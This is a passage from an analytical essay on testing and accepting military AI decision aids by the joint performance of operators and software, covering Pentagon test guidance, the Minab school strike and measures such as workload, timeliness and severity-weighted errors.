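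This challenges the first premise, since the effect on performance may not be the only one that matters. A crew of analysts might approve every flag within two seconds and never search for anything else. They would find the same 88 percent of launchers as the AI, while the more careful analysts in the original example found 85 percent. By joint performance alone, the first crew would be better, although nobody in it exercises any judgment.

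The objection is sound, but it is not a reason to accept the algorithm on its accuracy, because a test without operators cannot show whether they are in control. Michael Boardman, of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argued on the Seoul panel that because the user is accountable, testing has to cover the user's training, understanding of the system and ability to interact with it. In an earlier paper cited by the National Academies committee, Boardman and Butcher write that meaningful control requires people to have freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, enough understanding of the situation and the ability to predict what the system will do.

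Testers could check some of these conditions in the same trial, for example by recording how long operators have to decide and planting errors to see who notices them. Richard and colleagues advise recording when and why operators reject recommendations, since approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. An acceptance rule would need requirements for both control and performance.

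A trial cannot settle who is to blame when something goes wrong. ARLIS notes that if a machine acts faster than a person can, responsibility might lie with the operator, the developer or the organization that deployed it.

### Replacing the accuracy test or adding to it

In the strong version of the proposal, joint performance would replace accuracy as the acceptance criterion, so an aid with a mediocre algorithm would pass if crews did well with it. In the weaker version, an aid would have to reach a minimum standalone accuracy before operators try it, and joint performance would then decide whether it is accepted.

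The best reason for the strong version is that an accuracy threshold for the aid alone can exclude the better aid. Suppose a second launcher aid finds 80 percent of launchers alone, but its display is clear enough that analysts dismiss only 2 percent of its correct flags and spot 42 percent of the launchers it misses. That team finds 86.8 percent of launchers, compared with 85 percent with the first aid, yet a threshold of 86 percent would have kept the second aid out of the trial. Thresholds also influence what suppliers build. Kulveit and colleagues cite research in which maximizing an AI's accuracy could make the team less useful, because people found a more complex model harder to predict.

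But dropping the accuracy test would waste operators' time on hopeless software and lose information that a joint trial needs. Testers cannot calculate *u* and *c* without knowing what the AI answered in each case. A 2021 framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organization that advises the Pentagon, recommends assessing the abilities of both human and machine, since either may cause the team to fail. If a crew misses too many launchers, the program manager has to know whether to retrain the model or the analysts.

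Component tests can also cover rare cases that a few dozen operators would seldom meet in a trial. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* criticizes evaluations that test people and AI separately. It also criticizes those that report only average joint performance, because average gains can hide rare, severe failures.

The weaker version is therefore more defensible, provided the gate is low. A reasonable level is the lowest accuracy at which the team could still reach its required score, *T*. If operators reject none of the AI's right answers, the team scores a + (1 − a)c, so the gate should be

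a = (T − c)/(1 − c)

With a required score of 85 percent and a *c* of 0.42, this comes to about 74 percent. That is below the analysts' own 80 percent, so an aid could perform worse than its users and still get a trial.

### How far the advocates go

ARLIS comes closest to proposing an acceptance criterion for military AI. Its report recommends evaluating human and machine as one system, while also measuring the components and how well they fit together. It recommends that programs set measures based on operators' needs as requirements at the start of an acquisition, then develop tests to show compliance. It also says that simulation should never completely replace testing with operators. These recommendations cover most of the weaker version, but they don't include a rule that the joint result determines acceptance.

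David Helmer of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory put it more strongly on the REAIM panel, calling the usual measures of algorithms "inadequate" and saying that testing "MUST include the effect of the human". But the panel's summary also describes measuring the trade-off between an algorithm's reliability and a team's effectiveness as an open problem, which raises doubt about the fourth premise.

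Most of the panel's audience did not work mainly in testing. More than half of the audience agreed that human-centred testing means evaluating AI systems for their effectiveness with human operators, but more people disagreed than agreed that it means measuring human performance with those systems. Some may have taken the second statement to mean grading individuals.

The National Academies committee expects teams to outperform people or AI alone only if people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. It also wants user testing before each software update. However, most of its recommendations are for research, and none specifies a result that a team must reach before fielding.

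Singh and Szajnfarber want testers to treat the operators as part of the system under test. They propose using simulation to compare many possible roles for the human. The dissertation *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives* describes such simulations as a way to choose which arrangements to test further with people, so the simulations would come before an acceptance trial.

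*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes the most modest proposal. It recommends that program offices keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical measures "may not correlate directly to operational performance". A program office could do this and still accept an aid based on its algorithm's score.

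## What exactly is being accepted

A program office that accepts an aid based on joint performance has to specify which people, using which software, must reach the required result. The *unit of acceptance* is the exact combination of software, hardware, people, training and procedure to which a fielding decision applies.

A product's name is too vague to define what is being accepted. In March 2026, the Pentagon gave Palantir's Maven Smart System long-term status as a "program of record" (Hudson, 2026, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*). By October, Palantir's chief technology officer was saying that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). If the replacement included the Claude model that ran inside Maven, the name now refers to a different combination of software and model.

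### From the model to the whole staff

For the launcher aid, an official could choose among four units, listed here from narrow to wide.

| Unit | What a pass permits | Changes that void the result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Choosing it over other models and building it into a system | Retraining, a new threshold for flagging, a different sensor |
| Model in its host system | Giving it to operators for a trial | A different model, more heavily compressed images, a display that hides uncertain flags |
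| System with one trained operator | Giving it to analysts with the same training and workload | A shorter course, a redesigned screen, twice as many images per hour |
| Crew or staff with its procedures, data feeds and approval steps | Fielding it to units that work the same way | Fewer staff, a dropped approval step, a new or disconnected database |

Each unit contains the ones above it, so retraining the model voids all four results. A void result may still be right, but nobody can rely on it until someone shows that the change made no difference.

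The host system can affect a model's performance even before an operator is involved. A model that finds 88 percent of launchers in archived pictures may find fewer once the host has compressed the pictures to send them over a slow link. Sankar said that replacing Anthropic's AI had no operational impact. If he meant that the service kept running, a test of the new model in its host could confirm it, but only a trial with users could confirm that they work as well as before.

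In the third unit, "one operator" refers to a post rather than a person. Testers would have many analysts work separately, and the result would apply to anyone with the same training who later filled the post.

A good result for single operators can shrink when they work in a crew. Suppose analysts send a supervisor 40 reports an hour, and the supervisor can properly check 45. With an aid, the analysts work twice as fast and send 80. A trial that measured only the analysts would record a doubling of output, but the crew's output would rise only from 40 checked reports an hour to 45. The supervisor could keep up by cutting the time spent on each report from 80 seconds to 45, but would then probably miss more mistakes.

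The drawback of a wide unit is that its result goes out of date more easily, because there is more in it to change.

### The school strike in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ slightly.

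The Pentagon had not published the findings of its internal investigation by November 26, 2026. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that senior officials meant to withhold the findings until after the November elections. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials.

The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. A wall separating the two went up sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to NPR reporting carried by Michigan Public (2026). US databases continued to list the site as military. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

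*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes what officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg. The old record went into Maven with other candidates, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why. The pace of the first day's strikes left less time for confirmation. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the department's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site before the launch.

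If these accounts are right, the software could have passed tests of all three narrower units. Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures are old, and more accurate identification would not have helped, because the compound was a fixed site already on file. A test of the model in its host would have assumed that the target records were correct. Palantir sets a similar limit on its own responsibility, telling Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data". A trial of single operators using up-to-date records would have contained no outdated records for them to catch.

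The unconnected databases, the pace and the missing reviewers are features of only the widest unit, the whole staff. Even a trial of that unit would have revealed the problem only if testers had planted out-of-date records among the targets.

Sources disagree about how far AI contributed. O'Connor describes press reports that cite US officials and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, and blames the people who compiled the target lists. He argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. Both accounts trace the strike to an outdated record, but they differ on whether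 trust in Maven made anyone less likely to question it.

Other statements don't settle this. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired general believes a person made the final decision, but that person could have relied too much on Maven. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the strike was an indiscriminate attack resulting from a reckless failure to verify the target. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case that the United States committed war crimes.

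The strike does not prove that a wider test would have saved the school. Central Command's staff, working from the same record, might have hit the same site without Maven. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI that copies existing tasks can speed up such errors, and that nobody can tell whether a tool helps without assessing the results of operations.

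### Four hard cases

**One operator supervising many drones.** The unit being accepted has to include the number of drones. Suppose each drone needs a decision every ten minutes on average, and a decision takes 45 seconds. With *n* drones, the operator is busy for a share *b* = 45*n*/600 of the time. If requests arrive at random and decision times vary widely, the average wait before the operator turns to a request is 45*b*/(1 − *b*) seconds, by a standard queueing formula. The wait is 19 seconds with four drones and nearly seven minutes with 12. With 14, requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them.

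A pass with four drones therefore does not cover operation with 12. The unit also has to include what a drone does while it waits, because a seven-minute wait may be harmless if the drone circles but not if it flies on toward a target.

When a planning tool's output passes through several officers, the result to measure is the plan that the staff approves, because the tool's draft may change during review. Maven's output includes the unit to carry out a strike, the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti writes that military lawyers scrutinize the target list for such a strike, and that other reviewers check the targets again in the last day or two.

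Adding reviewers can protect less than it appears to. If three officers each catch half of all faulty plans and err independently, one faulty plan in eight gets through. If all three read the same summary and overlook the same faults, half get through. Reviewers at Minab may have been in that position, since Albergotti notes that people with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target. Testers therefore need to run the whole chain with its real data feeds.

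Testers also need to decide whether a trial should include optional steps. US doctrine includes target vetting, a check on the intelligence behind a target, but commanders may skip it. The Decoder reports that it's unclear whether anyone carried it out before the Minab strike. A trial that includes the check supports fielding the system only where the check is mandatory.

The definition fits worst when a general language model is used for tasks nobody specified, because without a specified task there is no result to measure. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. The US military nearly boarded the ship. A trial in which officers used the same chatbot to summarize documents would have provided no evidence about the analyst's use of it.

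An official could accept the model for a list of tested tasks and forbid the rest, but users will probably keep finding new uses for it. The official could instead record what people do with the model during a limited pilot, draw test tasks at random from those records, and accept the model for that mix of work, though the result no longer applies once the mix changes.

For tasks outside the mix, an official can accept at most a checking procedure. It might require a second person to find each of the model's claims in an original source before the claim enters an intelligence report. Testers can plant false claims and count how many that person misses.

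When **a weapon selects targets after launch**, nobody can reject its selection, so the human's part in the joint performance is the decision to launch. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically on their own and excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". It warns that independent action shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

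The launch crew still affects the result. Suppose the weapon attacks the wrong object in 2 percent of launches into areas with only military vehicles, and in 20 percent of launches into areas that also have civilian trucks. A crew that sends one launch in 20 into a mixed area has an error rate of 2.9 percent. If it sends one in four, the rate is 6.5 percent with the same weapon. The unit being accepted should therefore include the crew, the information it has about the area, and the limits it can set on where and for how long the weapon searches.

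Separate tests are more useful here than for an aid, because the crew and the weapon don't influence each other after launch. Testers can measure the weapon's errors in each type of area, record which areas crews choose, and combine the results. The calculation fails if crews launch into conditions that the weapon's trial did not cover.

### Where to draw the boundary

In all of these cases, what is accepted should include everything that can change the outcome and will stay fixed in use. For the launcher aid, that means the model version, the display, the training course, the number of images per hour if the unit limits it, and any compulsory review.

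Factors such as weather, camouflage, fatigue and the individual analyst affect the outcome but will not stay fixed. Testers should vary them in the trial, and the fielding decision should state the range tested. Factors that do not affect the outcome can be left out.

An arrangement counts as "fixed" only if someone has the authority and the duty to keep it that way. If a commander may send the second reviewer elsewhere on a busy night, testers should run the trial without that reviewer. At Central Command, a trial with all ten members of the civilian-harm team would not have shown how a staff with only one of them would perform. The official could make a minimum team size a condition of use, or have testers run the trial with the smallest team the command might have.

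Nobody knows in advance everything that can change the outcome. When in doubt, a program office should include an item and remove it only after tests show that it makes no difference. Program offices have reason to resist this, because changing any included item could force them to retest.

The unit being accepted can also be wider than any supplier's contract. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government has primary responsibility for the quality of the data fed into Maven. That may determine Palantir's obligations, but an official who approves a staff's use of Maven to select targets also accepts the government's databases and the people who keep them current.

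## What Pentagon test guidance says about operators

Counting the crew as part of the system being accepted achieves little unless someone tests the crew too. The Pentagon has one binding manual that requires test agencies to evaluate people and AI together, and three advisory documents on what to look for. None of the four sets a score a human-machine team must reach or a baseline it must beat.

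| Document | Force | Applies to | Main content on operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Binding | Operational tests of most AI, but not generative AI or reinforcement learning | Eight-part evaluation of human-machine integration, and a teaming evaluation strategy |
| Human-system integration framework (April 2024) | Advisory | AI-enabled systems | 13 concepts, with suggested tests |
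| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Advisory | Developmental tests | Summary of the 13 concepts |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems (September 2025) | Advisory | Systems that act physically on their own | Team measures, human performance standards, certification by task |

### The binding manual

The Department of Defense's manual applies on every acquisition pathway, including the faster ones. Under the manual, operational testing *may* include tests of the model as a standalone component, but tests of the model in its host system *must* cover its interaction with the human-machine team.

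Each service's operational test agency has to evaluate human-machine integration, which includes at least these eight parts:

1. the tasks that the system, "including the human", should carry out, and what might prevent it
2. usability
3. accuracy, unintended actions, response time and workload
4. how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected operating conditions
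5. the existence of confidence between the user and the system
6. the user's ability to recognize unexpected behavior and react to it
7. the instructions and resources that users receive
8. the operational effectiveness and suitability of human-machine teaming

The eighth part comes closest to joint performance. The sixth resembles *c*, the share of the AI's errors that a crew corrects. The manual gives no method for measuring either part, and some of the other parts are ambiguous.

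Accuracy is the most important example. The list describes it as how often the system correctly performs its tasks, and the first part counts the human as part of the system, so the launcher aid's accuracy would be the team's 85 percent. But the glossary defines accuracy for an AI-enabled system as the percentage of correct predictions "made by the model over a specific dataset", which would be 88 percent. A test agency could cite the manual to support reporting either figure.

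Workload is ambiguous too. Human-factors researchers usually use the word to mean the demands on a person, but in this list it means how much work the system can handle. A tester could record that an aid processes 5,000 images an hour and leave out how the analysts coped with them. The fifth part, confidence, is weak because it can also be high when analysts trust an aid far more than it deserves, which is how over-reliance starts.

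A program's test and evaluation strategy, which lays out its whole test effort, must include model metrics "such as accuracy, precision, and recall". It must also include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming, but the manual does not specify what goes in it. Test agencies must define criteria for adequate testing. The manual gives two examples, how closely the test data match the operational environment and how much they differ from the training data, but none about how many operators take part or how testers choose them.

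The manual also does not require a test of operators without the aid. An agency might run a realistic trial in which 20 analysts using the launcher aid find 85 percent of the launchers. It already knows from the program's metrics that the model alone finds 88 percent. But unless it also measures how many the analysts find unaided, 80 percent in this example, it cannot tell whether the aid helped them. It could call the teaming effective because the analysts completed their mission, or ineffective because they did worse than the model, and either verdict would comply with the manual.

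A program office that wants a joint acceptance criterion therefore has to write its own. The manual does help by requiring the test agency to test people and AI together.

The manual's exclusions may matter more than its ambiguities. It focuses on supervised learning, which is how developers train an image aid. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, software learns from rewards how to make a series of choices, so the method could suit a planning aid. The department intends to update the manual once test procedures for these kinds of AI mature. Until then, a language-model assistant falls under the general instruction on operational testing but not under the eight-part list.

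### The 13 concepts

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads its AI policy and, under the manual, issues methods and best practices for testing AI. The office's human-system integration framework is much more practical than the manual's list. Human-system integration is the engineering practice of designing and testing a system together with the people who use and maintain it.

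The Department of Defense's guidebook for AI-enabled systems summarizes the framework. It groups the 13 concepts by the stages of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that many officers know.

| Stage | Concepts | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and orient | Mental models; awareness of the system's limits; situational awareness; objectivity, usefulness and interpretability of information; explainable AI | Check whether users can predict what the system will do |
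| Decide | Trust and reliance; emergent behavior; workload | Measure workload in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Act | Division of tasks between people and AI; usability; training quality | Assess training on representative users |

Several of these recommendations would considerably improve a joint trial. Testers should assess training on typical warfighters, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews (hand-picked teams that make a product look good). They should not measure situational awareness, or the grasp of what is happening, only by asking people how aware they felt. They should also check whether users understand the on-screen information during realistic surges in workload.

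The guidance recommends measuring explanations by their effect on mission performance and users' decisions. In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, explanations made no detectable difference to team performance, so a program could not assume that adding them had helped.

The framework's treatment of trust is also better than the manual's. Under the framework, trust is well calibrated when a person's reliance on the system matches the system's performance, so blind confidence would count as a fault. But testers could still go wrong if they compared only overall rates of reliance and performance, because the result also depends on which answers people override. Measuring trust across operational conditions, as the framework advises, would reveal some of these problems, such as analysts trusting the aid as much in fog as in clear weather.

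The framework's main weakness is that some of its measures do not exist yet. CDAO found no off-the-shelf measures of explainability or of emergent behavior, which appears only when the parts of a system interact. It also called for new survey scales in several other areas. For situational awareness, it advised programs not to commit to the better measures unless they assign enough resources. That advice is sensible, but a program short of money could use it to justify leaving those measures out.

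A program could follow all 13 recommendations and describe in detail how its crews work with an aid, but still have no rule for deciding whether they work with it well enough.

### The two guidebooks

The guidebook for AI-enabled systems also recommends finishing standalone tests of an AI component before building it into a larger system, then adding parts gradually and testing often. That sequence would suit the weaker version of the joint-performance proposal, in which an aid must reach a minimum accuracy before operators try it, but the guidebook sets no minimum for either stage. It also recommends introducing systems to operational users early and evaluating the users again after fielding, because people often become less engaged in their work as AI takes over tasks.

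The Department of Defense's guidebook for autonomous systems has the most guidance on human-machine teams, although it excludes decision aids that do not act physically. The exclusion is a little odd because the guidebook's glossary uses a decision support system as an example of a "human in the loop". The guidebook's advice on testing such systems also fits the launcher aid well. It says testers should focus on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations clearly enough for people to make informed decisions.

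When a person only supervises a system, testers should check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person then responds effectively. The guidebook also recommends measures that account for stress, workload and fatigue.

One of its examples shows that ordinary reviews can miss problems between people and machines. In a 2023 case study by Bowers and Thomas, a team was preparing to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After the aircraft had been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team traced how each control action, by a person or by the software, could lead to an accident. It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight test procedures. Not all of the issues concerned people, but some procedures for handing control between the human and the software were ambiguous. This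 kind of analysis needs no crew or aircraft, so it is a cheap way to find some faults before a joint trial, though it can't show how often operators would make the mistakes it identifies.

Two of the guidebook's methods come close to an acceptance rule. With *human performance standards*, testers compare an autonomous system with the proficiency that the service already expects of people doing the same task. This provides a baseline, which the other documents lack, but it applies to the machine rather than the team. A drone that found 88 percent of launchers would pass against a human standard of 80 percent, even if its supervisors then dismissed half its reports. The guidebook notes that suitable human standards may not exist, and the department was still developing tools for this method when it published the guidebook.

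*Task-based certification* works more like the qualification of a pilot. Testers approve a system for particular tasks, add more as it matures, and withhold approval for tasks on which it has not proved trustworthy. They can assess joint performance on each task during certification. The method would suit the launcher aid, which testers might approve for desert images first and for snow later. However, the guidebook leaves testers to choose the measures and pass marks, and it warns that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

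The department acknowledges in the guidebook's executive summary that models and measures of human-autonomy teams are not yet "comprehensive or mature". The guidebook also lists measuring a team's effectiveness as a problem that current metrics do not solve. This may explain why no document sets a threshold, though a general manual could hardly set one number for image analysts, route planners and drone crews anyway. Even without better science, a manual could require each program to choose a joint measure, a baseline and a pass mark before its trial.

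### Revisions and allied guidance

The manual's treatment of operators appears not to have changed since December 2024. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists a new requirements process in January 2026 and a change to the instruction on acquisition pathways that April, but no revision of the AI test guidance. This is weak evidence, because the log's 2025 entries also omit the autonomous systems guidebook.

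The gap for generative AI has since become more serious. The February 2025 guidebook left the subject to later releases. By October 2026, the department's AI uses that GAO examined included agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. These systems usually run on generative models, so the binding list of operator evaluations would not cover them.

The closest counterpart abroad with wide support is a 2023 political declaration on the military use of AI. The United States, Britain, France and 55 other countries have endorsed it, but Russia, China and India have not. The declaration calls for training so that people who use or approve these systems understand their capabilities and limits, and for rigorous testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. It contains no measure of joint performance, so each country can decide what a crew must achieve.

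Helmer and colleagues, whose panel included a scientist from Britain's defence laboratory, go further by asking testers to involve users throughout the life cycle and to adapt older human-factors research methods to AI systems that need monitoring after deployment. Their paper offers expert advice and is not government policy.

### The offices that apply the rules

Guidance depends on people who can check whether programs follow it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves exceptions to the manual for programs on the office's oversight list. Other programs must also follow the manual, but their test plans do not need the Director's approval.

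Dropping programs from that list has not made up for the 2025 staff cuts. By a rough count, each authorized civilian position now covers 3.8 programs, up from 3.0, although the figures come from slightly different dates and leave out military staff and contractors.

Fast programs are especially likely to go unreviewed. The middle tier of acquisition is a pathway that lets programs skip some traditional steps to field new systems sooner. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports on a GAO audit released on June 30, 2026. The Director's office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of this pathway, but by February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts.

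Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the results. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, describes the end of public reporting on weapons tests. Congress must still receive the Director's reports on major weapons, but researchers will lose a possible source of evidence from realistic trials on how trained crews perform with AI. They already have few published experiments on this question.

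CDAO is also understaffed. It oversees Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, and manages the Responsible AI toolkit, which the manual refers testers to for details. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office responsible for this work had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. Three people could not examine the department's 378 uses of AI in any depth, let alone help each program design a trial with operators.

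GAO found problems with coordination as well as staffing. It recommended that CDAO define roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule for the forum in which officials discuss Responsible AI, and that it address its workforce needs. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI, a sign that the department was probably not acting on them.

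The Barrier Removal Board can waive testing rules not set by statute. It could presumably waive even the manual's eight-part evaluation, because that comes from department policy. The framework and the guidebooks need no waiver because they are not mandatory.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The department defends the changes mainly by citing speed, cost and simpler management. It says the cuts to the test office will save money, while critics quoted by Terrill warn of costly mistakes. Neither side has much evidence yet, because a fault that testers would have caught may take years to appear in the field.

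In 2025 the department also moved CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the official reasons included clearer long-term responsibility for the department's main AI platforms and simpler management and oversight. Supporters also argued that the move would bring technology from the laboratory into use faster. Shanahan, the former AI chief, objected that leaders who take away an office's direct reporting line to the top are telling the force "This isn't a priority."

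Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, disagreed, saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that bringing the department's innovation offices together under its chief technology officer had let CDAO move much faster.

The move could help with operator testing. The under secretary also oversees the office that wrote both guidebooks, so one official could now combine all three sources of advice into a single set of instructions. But that official is also under pressure to deliver AI quickly, and trials with crews are among the slowest parts of testing. The unfilled posts in Responsible AI suggest that speed has taken priority for resources so far.

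These reasons concern how the department organizes and pays for testing. They do not show that an algorithm's score can replace a trial with its users, and the manual still requires evaluating the algorithm and its users together unless the board has waived that requirement.

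## What to measure besides accuracy

The Pentagon's manual lets each program office choose its own measure of joint performance. An obvious one is the share of launchers that analysts find with the AI's help, but it doesn't capture how long they take, how much harm their mistakes would do, or how they would cope if the AI failed.

### Outcome measures and diagnostic measures

An *outcome measure* records what the team achieved, and a system passes or fails on it. A *diagnostic measure* helps explain that result. For example, the number of launchers that analysts miss is an outcome measure. A log showing that they dismissed most correct flags during the busiest hour is a diagnostic measure, and can help a program manager work out what to fix.

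Diagnostic measures make poor acceptance criteria because a good score can have a bad cause. Analysts may report a light workload because the aid has spared them tedious searching, or because they have stopped checking its answers.

*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) sets out the Institute for Defense Analyses framework, prepared for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The framework sorts measures into three groups and applies each to the human, the machine and the team as a whole.

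| Group | What it covers | Examples for the launcher aid |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team brings to the test | Analysts' training, the model's knowledge of launchers |
| Interaction | How its members work together during the test | Workload, shared awareness, stepping in to correct each other |
| Performance | What results | Success or failure, time, efficiency, risk taken |

Only the performance group contains outcomes. Wojton and colleagues want testers to collect the other measures too, because mission outcomes alone do not reveal a team's vulnerabilities. Analysts who approve every flag will score well on a day when the AI makes few errors, and a commander could not tell from that score that they might do worse when it makes more. Some interaction measures also have no obvious pass mark. The briefing cites research in which moderate intervention in a teammate's work improved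 performance and too much reduced it.

The framework sets no thresholds, and it uses the word "team" only when the machine pursues the same goal as the human, affects the situation and coordinates its actions. A machine that only carries out assigned functions, like the launcher aid, is a tool. Wojton and colleagues think existing methods work well for measuring people who use tools. Their confidence looks misplaced, because in many experiments people who got only fixed advice from an AI did worse than the AI alone. Testers should therefore collect interaction measures for simple aids too.

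The National Academies committee, in its chapter on team measures, distinguishes a *measure*, which is a scale such as minutes to a correct report, from a *metric*, which is a threshold on that scale, such as five minutes. The committee divides measures into individual thought processes, teamwork and outcomes. It regards measures of workload and situation awareness as well studied, but says researchers still need to establish whether the many competing measures of trust and understanding are reliable and valid.

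Teamwork measures rely mainly on records of who communicated with whom. The committee cites a 2018 study by McNeese and colleagues in which an AI teammate communicated less proactively than human teammates. Over time the people also became less proactive, and coordination suffered. A short trial that recorded only mission results could easily miss a decline like that.

### Time to a correct decision

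For the launcher aid, time to a correct decision runs from the arrival of an image to a correct report, and software can log both moments. Wojton and colleagues define timeliness more loosely, as either the time to complete the task or the share of the assigned time the team spends on it, whether or not the answer is right.

Even the average time to a correct answer can mislead. A team that finds only the easy launchers, in three minutes each, has a better average than a team that finds those just as fast and also finds the hard ones in ten minutes each. Testers can avoid this by setting a deadline, such as how long a launcher usually stays in one place, and measuring the share of launchers that the team correctly reports by then. At a minimum, they should report the average time alongside the share found.

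Any measure of speed also has to include the time a person takes to decide. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* gives results from DASH 3, an experiment in planning with AI. The AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best systems' plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Reporting validity with speed is good practice, but these figures compare the machines' output with people's and leave out the time an officer would need to read, check and approve a machine's plan.

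Officers may need a long time to review machine-generated solutions. In the earlier DASH 2 experiment, according to the U.S. Department of War, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. Ten seconds is probably too short to catch the subtle errors that planning algorithms made in other recent Air Force tests, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts with the DASH 3 results.

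### Errors weighted by consequence

*Severity weighting* gives each type of error points in proportion to its harm, and testers add up the points. An error rate counts every mistake equally, so missing a launcher that may then fire counts the same as reporting a civilian truck as a launcher, which may get the truck destroyed and its driver killed.

Testers collect this measure by comparing every final decision with the reference standard and sorting the errors into classes. Commanders and military lawyers should set the classes and their points before the trial, when nobody knows which values would favor the aid. A trial on recorded images can count only the trucks that analysts report, not those that a missile hits. If the unit of acceptance includes later reviewers, testers should count the errors that those reviewers miss.

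Weighting is a form of what Wojton and colleagues call *optimality*, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They caution that such calculations usually need more information than people have when making real decisions. A weighted total can also obscure how few grave errors it includes. If each mistake involving a civilian truck counts for 50 points and a trial produces two, a third would raise that part of the total by half.

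### Workload and situation awareness

Testers usually measure workload (the demands on the operator) with NASA-TLX, a questionnaire with six rating scales. They can also ask for a single rating during the task, which catches peaks that operators may forget by the end of a shift.

Workload and performance do not always change together. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 active-duty US Army aviators managed four simulated tasks at once, including tracking a target and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation, on their own initiative or when prompted after their performance dropped. Each 10 percent increase in the use of automation was associated with a 1.06-point higher task score, but with no detectable fall in rated workload. The researchers suggest that the aviators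 kept monitoring the automation.

The aviators' results improved but their workload did not fall, so a program office that had promised to lighten their work would have broken that promise. The aviators were also more likely to follow a prompt when they rated their workload higher. If the same is true of image analysts, they may be most likely to accept a wrong flag when they are busiest, so testers should match workload ratings to individual decisions instead of averaging them over a day.

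Situation awareness consists of noticing what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the best-known method of measuring it, the situation awareness global assessment technique, testers stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions with known answers. They might ask an analyst how many vehicles are near a bridge and which way a convoy is heading.

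The score depends heavily on which questions testers ask. An analyst might know the position of every vehicle the aid has flagged and nothing about the rest of the image, so testers should ask about things the aid did not point out as well as things it did. Pausing the trial to ask questions gives people a rest and hints about what to watch, so it is better not to pause during the part that decides acceptance.

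### Catching the AI's errors and recovering from them

Helmer and colleagues say that many military systems depend on a person to fix the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check effectively whether people can do this. They add that testers often fail to account for people overruling a machine that was right.

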